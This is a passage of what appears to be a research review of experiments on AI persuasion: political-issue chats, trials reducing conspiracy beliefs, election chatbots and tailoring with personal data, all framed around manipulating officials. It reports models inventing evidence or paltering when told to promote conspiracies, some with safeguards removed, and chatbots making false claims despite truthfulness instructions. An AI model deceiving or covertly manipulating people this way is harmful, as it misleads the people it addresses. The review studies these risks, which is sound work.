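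This need for data matters even more when the targets are high-level decision-makers. The reward model learned which replies change the opinions of panel members. An attacker targeting finance ministers would probably not have thousands of recorded conversations with them, and replies that persuade panel members may not persuade ministers.

A smaller study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), reached a different conclusion about imitation. Its 835 American participants read static texts on ten divisive issues. Dalmiere and colleagues first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing requests, and then on persuasive arguments. The second stage increased opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model. A third stage, which trained the model to prefer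 the more persuasive of two arguments, added almost nothing.

The study is weak evidence against the 2025 result. Training on conspiracy websites may have made the model worse at writing arguments, in which case part of the gain came from undoing that damage. Dalmiere and colleagues also found that texts from GPT-4 changed opinions no more than neutral texts did, which is inconsistent with the effects of static messages in the larger experiments. They did not preregister their analysis plan.

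### What more claims do to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the claims were true by having a version of GPT-4o with web search score each one from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By this measure, 81% of all claims were accurate.

Accuracy was generally lower in the conditions that persuaded best. The table shows the four models in the last experiment. Its first, second and fourth columns of figures are for the information prompt.

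| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Accurate claims, other prompts | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10.9 | 84% | 90% | 10.4 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 72% | 82% | 15.5 pp |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 27.8 | 62% | 78% | 15.4 pp |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 45% | 73% | 11.8 pp |

Every model became less accurate when it had to supply more facts. The reward model had a smaller effect, cutting the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points among the open models. Imitating persuasive conversations made the same models 4.9 points more accurate but no more persuasive. In the 500 conversations that combined the most persuasive conditions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

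Human fact-checkers agreed well with the AI checker's accuracy scores, with a correlation of 0.84. But they checked only messages from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was among the most accurate models, and none from Grok-3. Accuracy also varied between experiments for the same model. GPT-4.5 with its ordinary training was accurate 70% of the time in the second experiment and 81% in the third.

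False claims might be what persuades people, since someone who can invent statistics can always find one that fits. To test this, the researchers gave one group a Llama model with instructions to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it doesn't show how persuasive a model that lied often and skilfully would be.

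Among conditions with the same total number of claims, the researchers also found no sign that those with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. In the last experiment, each extra accurate claim was associated with a gain of about 0.31 points, and each extra inaccurate claim with almost none. Grok-3 probably explains part of this difference, because it made the most claims and the least accurate ones, and may have been less persuasive for other reasons. Inaccuracy therefore looks more like a by-product of asking models for many facts than a cause of persuasion.

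In the 2026 contests, by contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that the total number of claims predicted a group's persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. The two results may differ because the experiments used different models and issues, and neither experiment assigned true and false claims at random. Neither result supports the idea that false claims persuade better than true ones.

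Listeners mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. Listeners also had little reason to check the claims, unlike an official about to sign an order.

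### What would still work on an expert

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive, but their data can't distinguish among them. The explanations lead to different forecasts for someone who knows the subject and can check what she reads.

Each claim might add a little to the case, which would make an expert harder to persuade, because claims she already knows add nothing and she can discard the false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot makes 37 claims to a transport minister about road tolls. She already knows 80% of them, and 30% of the rest are false. That leaves about five new and true claims, roughly as many as a coached debater made in a conversation. The chatbot could still persuade her, but it would lose most of the advantage it gets from making so many claims.

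Alternatively, most claims might have no effect, and a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. If each claim has a 3% chance of being that argument, the chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 31% for 12 claims and 68% for 37. For an expert who has heard most of the arguments, the chance per claim might be 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of 37 claims succeeds would be only 17%. But if one does succeed, checking it gives her little protection, because her staff will confirm it if it is true.

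Finally, people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. This explanation is the least likely to hold for an expert with time to check, and a long list could even make the chatbot less persuasive if she found several errors in it. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who caught the AI arguing for a wrong answer followed its later advice less often. The number of arguments could still sway an expert who is in a hurry or working outside her field, as ministers often are.

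In the panel data, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This difference is only a hint that facts persuade less when they are not new.

Of the three explanations, the search for the one decisive argument gives a chatbot the best chance of persuading an expert, because it doesn't depend on her being careless or ignorant. It also makes fact-checking an incomplete defence. A fact-checker would find no errors in a chatbot's 37 true claims, even if it had left out every fact on the other side.

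## Firm beliefs: the trials on conspiracy theories and vote choice

Officials usually have settled views on questions in their own field. The large trials on political issues are a poor guide to how they would respond, because Hackenburg and colleagues chose many of the issues for their middling public support.

Two other sets of trials come closer to the situation of high-level decision-makers. In one, chatbots argue with people who believe a conspiracy theory, and in the other they argue with voters before a national election. The participants are members of the public without an official's expertise, but most hold a definite view before the conversation begins, so the trials help show how much a firm belief protects someone from persuasion.

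### The conspiracy trials

Many psychologists have doubted that evidence can shift belief in conspiracy theories, because they think people hold these beliefs to satisfy a need, such as feeling in control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, proposed a simpler explanation, that earlier corrections failed because they did not address each person's particular reasons for believing. Two people who think NASA faked the moon landing may rely on quite different evidence, and a standard rebuttal may address neither person's reasons. A language model can respond to the reasons a particular person gives.

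Their experiments, run on American adults, had five steps:

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory she believes and the evidence that convinced her.
2. A language model condenses this into one sentence, and she rates her belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
3. The researchers keep her in the analysis only if she described a real conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above.
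4. A computer assigns her at random to a persuasive conversation or to an active control. The persuading model, GPT-4 Turbo, knows her rating, and her own account of her reasons opens the conversation.
5. After three rounds, about eight minutes on average, she rates the same sentence again.

The persuasive conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control did in the first experiment (95% CI 13.8 to 19.7) and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers had told participants they were talking to an AI.

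These figures come from the original paper, about which *Science* has since published an expression of concern. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers told the journal that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently. In September 2026 they corrected the paper's data archive, which now covers 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still shows a fall in belief of about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that they maintain the findings stand. Later trials by members of the same team found effects of similar size, so the finding no longer depends on the 2024 data alone.

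Most participants still held their belief, but less strongly. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who argued with the AI ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, takes this as a reason to keep the older theories, since the needs behind the beliefs remain. Similarly, a minister whose confidence in a programme falls from 80 to 65 out of 100 will probably still fund it.

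### Taking the conversation apart

The 2024 trial could not show which part of the conversation changed participants' beliefs. They might have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, enjoyed having a patient listener, or found the facts convincing. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations on 2,193 Americans who believed in conspiracy theories by changing one feature at a time.

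The first of the two experiments used GPT-4 and had 1,290 participants, whose belief averaged about 82 at the start. The standard conversation, which closely copied the 2024 design, lowered belief by 10.9 points. The table compares it with seven variants. A positive difference means the variant worked better than the standard conversation, after adjusting for starting belief.

| Variant | What changed | Fall in belief | Difference from standard (95% interval) |
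|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Replies as short as possible while still persuasive | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Abstracted summary | The rated sentence left out the participant's evidence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Adversarial | Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Just the facts | The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
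| Belief first | Participants rated their belief before explaining their evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| Overt | Researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| No facts | The AI could not use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

Only the ban on facts clearly weakened the effect. The AI still told participants that the theory was false, but it had to rely on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked them to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. Belief fell by 3.8 points, but some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, since belief fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group.

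The ban removed several things at once, including specific facts, citations and logical argument, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. In an analysis of the AI's opening messages, larger changes in belief were associated with factual rebuttal and with citing sources and experts, and had almost no association with rapport or storytelling. But the researchers did not assign those features at random, and another AI model coded the messages.

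The other six results are imprecise. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. If a warning had reduced the AI's effect by 3 points, the comparison would probably have missed it. The results support the weaker conclusion that none of these features is essential on its own, because each of the six variants very probably kept at least half of the effect.

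The Overt result is directly relevant to officials, who often know that a source wants something from them. Being warned of this did not come close to cancelling the effect. Persuasion also does not seem to depend on people believing that a machine is especially neutral. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 955 people, in which those who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs by a comparable amount.

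The second experiment in *Just the Facts* had 903 participants, used GPT-5.2 and tested whether the conversation was necessary. Some participants instead read a single message that answered the reasons they had given, and they could not reply to it. The full conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the control, and the single message by 10.3 points more. The message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was more persuasive than a static message by a wider margin on political issues, but their static messages did not answer anything the reader had written. Much of the benefit of a conversation may come from learning the listener's reasons, and an attacker could often find an official's reasons in their speeches.

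### Fewer words, no measurable loss

In the Concise condition, the AI wrote 52% fewer words than in the standard conversation and made 32% fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2), yet belief fell slightly more. This seems to contradict the evidence that AI persuades by making many claims.

The trials on political issues lead to a rough prediction of the expected loss. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.30 points, so 8.5 fewer claims should cost about 2.6. In the 2026 contests, the gain from each extra claim shrank as the claims mounted up. Cutting an AI from about 37 claims to 12 cost it 4.2 points there, and if each halving costs the same amount, the loss from going down to 17.7 would be

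4.2 × log(26.2 / 17.7) / log(37 / 12) = 1.5 points.

The experiment could not have reliably detected a loss of 1.5 or 2.6 points. Still, the results fit the smaller loss better, because 1.5 points lies at the edge of the interval for the Concise variant and 2.6 points lies outside it. The comparison is rough because the two teams studied different topics and used different AI models to count claims.

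The shorter replies also kept the most useful material. The AI cut rapport-building far more than rebuttals, and the share of its claims that were specific, checkable facts hardly changed. Each conversation still had about 8 such facts, compared with about 12 in the standard version and fewer than 1 under the ban on facts. Going from almost no facts to 8 made a large difference, but going from 8 to 12 made no measurable difference, which is roughly consistent with diminishing returns.

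Reply speed may explain the rest of the contradiction, because the constrained AI in the 2026 contests also answered slowly and the Concise AI did not. Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion depends on finding the right counterevidence, not on the volume of facts. If so, a chatbot that an official limits to a few short paragraphs could be nearly as persuasive as one that writes pages.

### Which believers moved least

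*Just the Facts* also compares different kinds of believers, although the researchers chose these comparisons after seeing the data. People's initial confidence made no clear difference to the effect, which held even among the most convinced fifth.

The importance of the belief may matter more. In the 2024 trial, the effect was smaller among people who rated the theory more important to their worldview, and it was 5.8 points (95% CI 0.3 to 11.4) among those who gave the highest rating. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the effect was 9.8 points among people who called the theory very or extremely important and 14.7 among everyone else. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11), but it is in the same direction. A policy that a minister has staked her career on is probably more like the important beliefs.

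People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. Yet believers whose trust was one standard deviation below average still moved 10.7 points more than the control group. The effect was also 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in open-mindedness, measured as willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence. However, participants took this test about 12 days after the conversation, and those who had changed their minds may have described themselves as more open-minded as a result.

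Participants whose friends and family shared their belief were not clearly protected from persuasion, nor were those who reported having heard many counterarguments before. The second result is surprising, because an expert's main defence is supposed to be that she already knows the arguments. But the measure combined answers on whether participants had heard many arguments against the belief and whether they had discussed it with people who disagreed, so it doesn't show whether they had already met the AI's particular arguments. Participants who, when asked separately, called the earlier arguments weak or unconvincing changed their beliefs less, though they may simply have been quicker to dismiss any argument. These answers can't show how an official would respond in her own field, where she has usually heard the strongest case against her position.

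Related trials tested AI conversations on harder cases. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports that they also work on beliefs bound up with religious and ethnic prejudice. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used the method soon after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, when even investigators knew little. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the chatbot countered the theories among 1,514 believers while the theories were still spreading. It could admit that the evidence was incomplete and question the believer's reasoning. Its effect on firm beliefs therefore doesn't depend on decades of published rebuttals, which matters for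 officials, who often make decisions during a crisis.

### Arguing for the false side

In all of these trials, the AI argued for the side with better evidence. If chatbots persuade people with facts, talking someone into a false belief might be harder than talking them out of one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They released the first version in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

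Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75. The AI then argued for or against the theory. It was allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third, which required accurate and truthful arguments. Afterwards, the researchers told all participants whose AI had argued for the theory that it might have lied, and a second AI rebutted its false claims.

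The table shows how far belief moved in the intended direction and, when the AI argued for the theory, how many of its supporting claims an AI fact-checker rated false.

| AI model | Rise when arguing for | Fall when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
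| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, the AI was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth. People could not check its claims during the conversation, so invented facts could persuade them just as real ones could. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as no more biased than the one that rebutted it. However, large shifts in belief were more common when the AI argued against a theory, with 16% of participants moving by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

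Telling GPT-4o to be truthful made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but no less effective at rebutting them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI did not really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it once it began to set out accurate facts. GPT-5.2 did this without being told to be truthful. When researchers asked it to promote conspiracy theories, it argued against them in most conversations, and belief in them fell by 14 points as a result. A truthful AI is therefore a safeguard, but only if the persuader picks a model that stays truthful under the instructions it is given.

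When GPT-4o followed its instructions and promoted the conspiracy theory using accurate claims, it still kept 64% of its usual effect. When it was free to invent evidence, the most accurate quarter of its conversations still raised belief by 11 or 12 points. A chatbot can mislead with true statements by choosing the suspicious ones and leaving out their context, which philosophers and psychologists call paltering.

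The people in these experiments were already undecided, so the results can't show whether an AI could talk a firm sceptic into a false belief. The researchers leave that question to future work. The experiments also had no control group, although in earlier trials people who chatted about an unrelated topic barely changed their ratings.

Two other findings are relevant to officials. Across all four experiments combined, more educated people and frequent AI users were harder to persuade, and people who trusted AI were easier to persuade. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the share who would publicly post in its favour dropped by 24 percentage points. Among those who heard the case for it, that share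 rose by about 9 points with Claude and with Grok, but neither increase was statistically significant. Beliefs had moved by similar amounts in both directions, so people seem to have been more cautious about repeating a dubious claim in public than about believing it. Officials have to defend their decisions in public, which might restrain them in the same way.

### Three national elections

Conspiracy believers are unusual in holding a view that the evidence mostly contradicts. Voters are more like officials in this respect, because each side of an election has real arguments. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The participants were more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians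 and 2,118 Poles.

In the American trial, participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger shift was about four times the effect of advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

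The researchers also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how much more often people chose a candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot than after talking to the opponent's.

| Country | Candidate | Difference in vote choice | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 pp | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 pp | 1.0 to 3.4 |
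| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 pp | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 pp | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 pp | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 pp | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These figures overstate the effect of a single chatbot, because the comparison group talked to a chatbot that argued for the opposing candidate. The change from before the conversation to after it is a better guide. By that measure, the pro-Harris chatbot raised her vote by 2.1 points and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his by 1.4. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

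In the United States, some of the gain came from firmer support among people who already leaned towards the candidate. The pro-Trump chatbot made Trump supporters 2.6 points more likely to say they would vote, and the pro-Harris chatbot had almost the same effect on Harris supporters. Nearly all of this increase came from people who had not already put their chance of voting at 100%.

Facts also mattered for vote choice, but less consistently. In Canada, an AI that had to avoid facts and evidence raised Poilievre's vote by 2.5 points instead of 7.2. The same restriction made no significant difference to Carney's vote, or to either candidate's vote in Poland. Vote choice can miss smaller shifts in opinion, since someone can warm to a candidate without switching. From the experiments as a whole, Costello and colleagues conclude in *Just the Facts* that removing facts made the chatbots much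 less persuasive in both countries.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real campaigns. Scimex reports in *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* that the AI also made false claims despite instructions to be truthful. This weakens the case for relying on such instructions as a safeguard.

### Do settled views move less?

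The American effects were roughly a third of the Canadian ones, and an obvious explanation is that American voters had more settled views. Trump was running for the third time, and almost all adults must have had an opinion of him. The evidence for a difference between the United States and Canada is fairly solid, since their confidence intervals do not overlap. The evidence for a difference between the United States and Poland is weaker, because the interval for Nawrocki overlaps with both American ones.

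But the countries differ in other ways. Canadians and Poles could choose among several parties, so a chatbot might have won over supporters of smaller parties close to its candidate without persuading anyone to switch sides. This probably doesn't explain the Polish result, because the effects were similar when the researchers asked about a runoff between the two leading candidates. The trials also took place at different times and used different prompts. Three countries are too few to separate these explanations.

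In the American trial, the chatbots moved opponents of their candidate more than supporters. This difference isn't evidence against the idea, because supporters start near the top of the scale and have little room to move. Better evidence is that strong partisans also moved, though the shifts were small, as PsyPost reports in *AI can change political opinions*.

The conspiracy trials don't fit well with the idea that holding a firm view in itself protects people from persuasion. Believers whose belief started at about 80 out of 100 moved by 13 points compared with a control group, close to what the best models achieved on British policy issues, where few people had strong views. People who were undecided about their conspiracy theory moved by 12 or 13 points when GPT-4o argued against it, about as much as the firm believers.

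The difference may be better explained by how many good arguments the listener has yet to hear. A person who thinks NASA faked the moon landing has usually never met someone who could answer her particular evidence, and the AI can give her many facts that are new to her, nearly all of them against the theory. An American voter in the autumn of 2024 had heard the best case for both candidates many times. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Believers who had already heard many counterarguments moved just as much, which is evidence against it, though the measure was crude.

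If this is right, a senior official working in her own field is more like the American voter than the conspiracy believer. Her advisers, opponents and lobbyists have already given her the main arguments, so a chatbot would have little to add. She would be easier to persuade on a subject outside her field, where she may have formed a firm opinion from a few briefings and never heard it challenged. There she could be as confident as the conspiracy believers, and counterarguments could surprise her nearly as easily.

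## What personal data adds to an argument

Campaigns have long tailored arguments to groups of voters, and a language model can tailor them to each listener at almost no cost. Officials seem especially exposed because strangers can find out so much about them. In experiments on the public, however, arguments that an AI tailored with personal data have been little more persuasive than its good general arguments. None of those experiments tested an AI with a detailed file on an official, so they don't show how much such a file would help.

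### Four kinds of personal data

An AI can draw on four kinds of knowledge about a listener, and researchers have tested some of them much more than others.

| What the AI knows | Example for a minister | Tests on real listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Age, education, party | Several persuasion experiments |
| Stated reasons | Why she supports a rail project, in her own words | The trials on conspiracy theories and on British political issues |
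| Past conversations or writing | Speeches, articles, her history with an AI assistant | A field experiment on Reddit that used posting histories, and a study of advice that used past chats |
| A rich personal file | Interests, loyalties, finances, health, the decisions on her desk | No persuasion experiment described here |

An AI learns more about a listener's views on an issue from the reasons she gives than from her demographics, which show only what similar people tend to think. Any chatbot picks up some of these reasons during a conversation, because the listener types them. Experiments on tailoring in conversation therefore measure what an AI gains from having personal data in advance, compared with an AI that learns about the listener only from the conversation.

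### Conflicting results from 2024

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reported the first large test of political tailoring by a language model. GPT-4 wrote messages to suit each reader's demographic attributes. Both tailored and generic messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive, regardless of which attributes GPT-4 used or how many.

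The researchers suggest that the best argument for a policy may be the same for nearly everybody, which would leave little to tailor. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what small demographic groups believe, so its tailored messages did not fit them.

Matz and colleagues reached a more positive result the same year. Messages that ChatGPT matched to people's personality traits or political ideology did better than unmatched ones, according to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). The outcomes included how persuasive people found a message, which is weak evidence, and how much they were willing to pay or donate, which is closer to a real choice.

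Teeny and Matz then warned in a published letter that the political result does not prove that tailoring cannot make AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model and one way of instructing it, and they expected later experiments to find larger effects.

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, matched advertisements to two personality traits and found that 400 people liked the AI's ads about as much as those by human experts (51.1% against 48.9%). Because the study compared AI with human writers, it can't show what the matching itself added.

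### The debate study

The best-known evidence for tailoring in conversation comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They matched 900 people online with an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant, to debate one of 30 American social and political questions, such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each debate had five steps:

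1. The participant reports her gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.
2. She rates her agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5.
3. A computer assigns her a side at random, which may not be the side she believes in.
4. She and her opponent exchange opening arguments, rebuttals and conclusions over ten minutes.
5. She rates her agreement again.

In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the six answers from the first step. GPT-4 also had instructions to use them to make its arguments more convincing. The table compares the odds that a participant ended up closer to her opponent's side with the odds in a debate against a human who had no data. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

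| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Leaving out the cases in which they were equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time. This figure comes from the 81.2% increase in odds, which means odds of 1.81 to 1, or a probability of 1.81 / (1 + 1.81).

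That figure compares an AI that has personal data with a human who has none, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using an AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The odds ratio for that comparison is about 1.81 / 1.22, an increase of nearly 49% in the odds. The original article reported this gain as statistically significant (P = 0.04).

In *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported that they had made a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, and the 48.7% increase has an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now write that this comparison does not conclusively show that personal data gave GPT-4 any extra advantage. GPT-4 still had an advantage over humans, but this may be due more to its general skill than to the data.

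Other details also limit what the debates can show about officials. No group skipped the debate, so the results only compare opponents with one another. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. People may persuade themselves of a position by defending it, and officials seldom do that when they read an assistant's answer. On the ten topics about which people felt most strongly, GPT-4 with personal data had a 64.2% advantage over a human, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%. That range is too wide to show whether tailoring works on firm views.

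### Half a percentage point

Hackenburg and colleagues tested tailoring on a much larger scale in their 2025 experiments on British political issues. Each experiment compared AI persuaders that had personal data with AI persuaders that did not. The researchers supplied the data in three ways:

- **In the prompt.** The model received the participant's starting opinion and her written explanation of it.
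- **In training.** The researchers trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the participant's opinion, reasons and nine further items. These included age, party, knowledge of politics, trust in AI and how important she found the issue.
- **In the choice of reply.** The reward model, which picks the most persuasive of several drafts, saw the same opinion, reasons and nine items for a random half of the participants.

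Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 percentage points (95% CI 0.22 to 0.64). Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of a conversation without it at 8.5 points, so the data made the AI about 5% more persuasive. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

The third method may underestimate the effect of personal data, because the reward model could choose only from the drafts it was given. But the first method gave the model the listener's reasons, which are much more specific than demographics, and it didn't work noticeably better.

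### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Most of the disagreement disappears once both studies answer the same question, which is how much personal data adds to the same AI.

| | Debate study | 2025 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Six demographic items | Opinion and stated reasons, in some cases with nine more items |
| Size of the comparison | 150 people debated GPT-4 with data and 150 without | About 91,000 conversations |
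| Room for the AI's arguments | Three turns of one or two sentences | Seven turns on average |
| Gain from the data | 48.7% higher odds (−2.9% to +127.6%) | 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) |

The debate study was too small to reliably detect a gain as small as the one the larger project found. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 with personal data had an advantage over a human of 0.36 points on the five-point scale (95% CI 0.12 to 0.60). Because that scale spans four points, this is about 9 points on a 0–100 scale, with a standard error of about 3. As a rule of thumb, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, which here is about 8.5 points. A comparison between the two GPT-4 groups would be at least as noisy. The study could therefore reliably detect a gain from personal data only if it were as large as the effect of an entire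 untailored conversation in the 2025 experiments.

By the same rule, the 2025 experiments could detect an effect as small as about 0.3 points. Their gain of 0.43 points is equivalent to roughly 3% higher odds on the debate study's scale, which is within that study's wide interval of 3% lower odds to more than double the odds. The best explanation of the conflict is therefore that the well-known figure of 81.2% combined the effects of the AI's skill and the personal data it had, and that the debate study had too few participants to separate them.

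A real difference could exist alongside this statistical one. GPT-4 had room for only a few sentences in the debates, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more. A chatbot that makes twenty claims over seven turns will probably include the argument that suits the listener, even without her data. Nobody has tested this by varying both the length of the AI's messages and its access to personal data in the same experiment.

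The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues doesn't help either, because only one of its 12 comparisons involved tailoring, and that one comes from the debate study.

### When the profile is wrong

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested donation appeals by showing Americans six short posts from cancer charities and letting them divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's profile (one of 24 combinations of age, gender, politics and religiosity), and some suited the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might read an appeal written for young, left-wing women with no religion.

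In the first experiment, with 658 participants, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and posts written for the wrong profile raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts written for the wrong profile. Tailoring raised about a quarter of a cent more per post.

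It isn't clear that the AI's tailoring produced this gain. Both experiments used the same AI posts, and only the human writers changed. The first group had academic training in behavioural science, while the second were panel members writing for people like themselves. The effect of tailoring on donations did not differ significantly between AI and human posts. Readers in the second experiment rated the AI's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 against 4.94 out of 7), but they rated its posts tailored to the wrong profile lower, at 4.55.

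If that pattern holds elsewhere, a persuader with unreliable data would do better to send the generic message. But the profiles in these experiments were wrong on almost everything, while a real file is more likely to be out of date on one or two points.

### Assistants that remember, and simulated clients

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the study that gave an AI the most detailed information about real people, though it did not measure persuasion on a chosen issue. For five days, 992 people discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had a summary of a long survey about the participant's personality, life events and habits. Another group's remembered the previous days' conversations, and a control group's had no personal information.

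Participants noticed the personalization, but after the first session both groups with personalized chatbots were less inclined to follow the AI's advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Memory can't have caused this in the second group, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. That chatbot already had instructions to personalize its replies, which the researchers suggest may explain the difference.

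The gap narrowed over the week as people in all three groups became more willing to take advice. Familiarity with the chatbot appeared to matter more than the personal data it had. After five days, neither personalized group was more likely than the control group to accept impossible suggestions from the AI. The group whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, though this result was exploratory. An official who uses the same assistant for months would be familiar with it and have a history stored in its memory, and five days is a short time to judge the effect of either.

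The closest test of how a detailed personal file affects persuasion used simulated people. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles covering traits such as personality and speaking style, and had a language model play each person as a "client". Ten models then each tried to change the client's mind. When the persuading model could read the client's full profile, its persuasion score in debates rose by 18.24% on average, a little under one point on a nine-point scale.

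This is better evidence of an upper limit than of the effect on a real person, because the model playing the client worked from the same profile that the persuader read. A language model also awarded the scores. In a check with five real people and 50 conversations, the persuasion scores from real and simulated clients correlated at only 0.45. Inaccurate profiles had little effect in these simulations, but they hurt the donation appeals.

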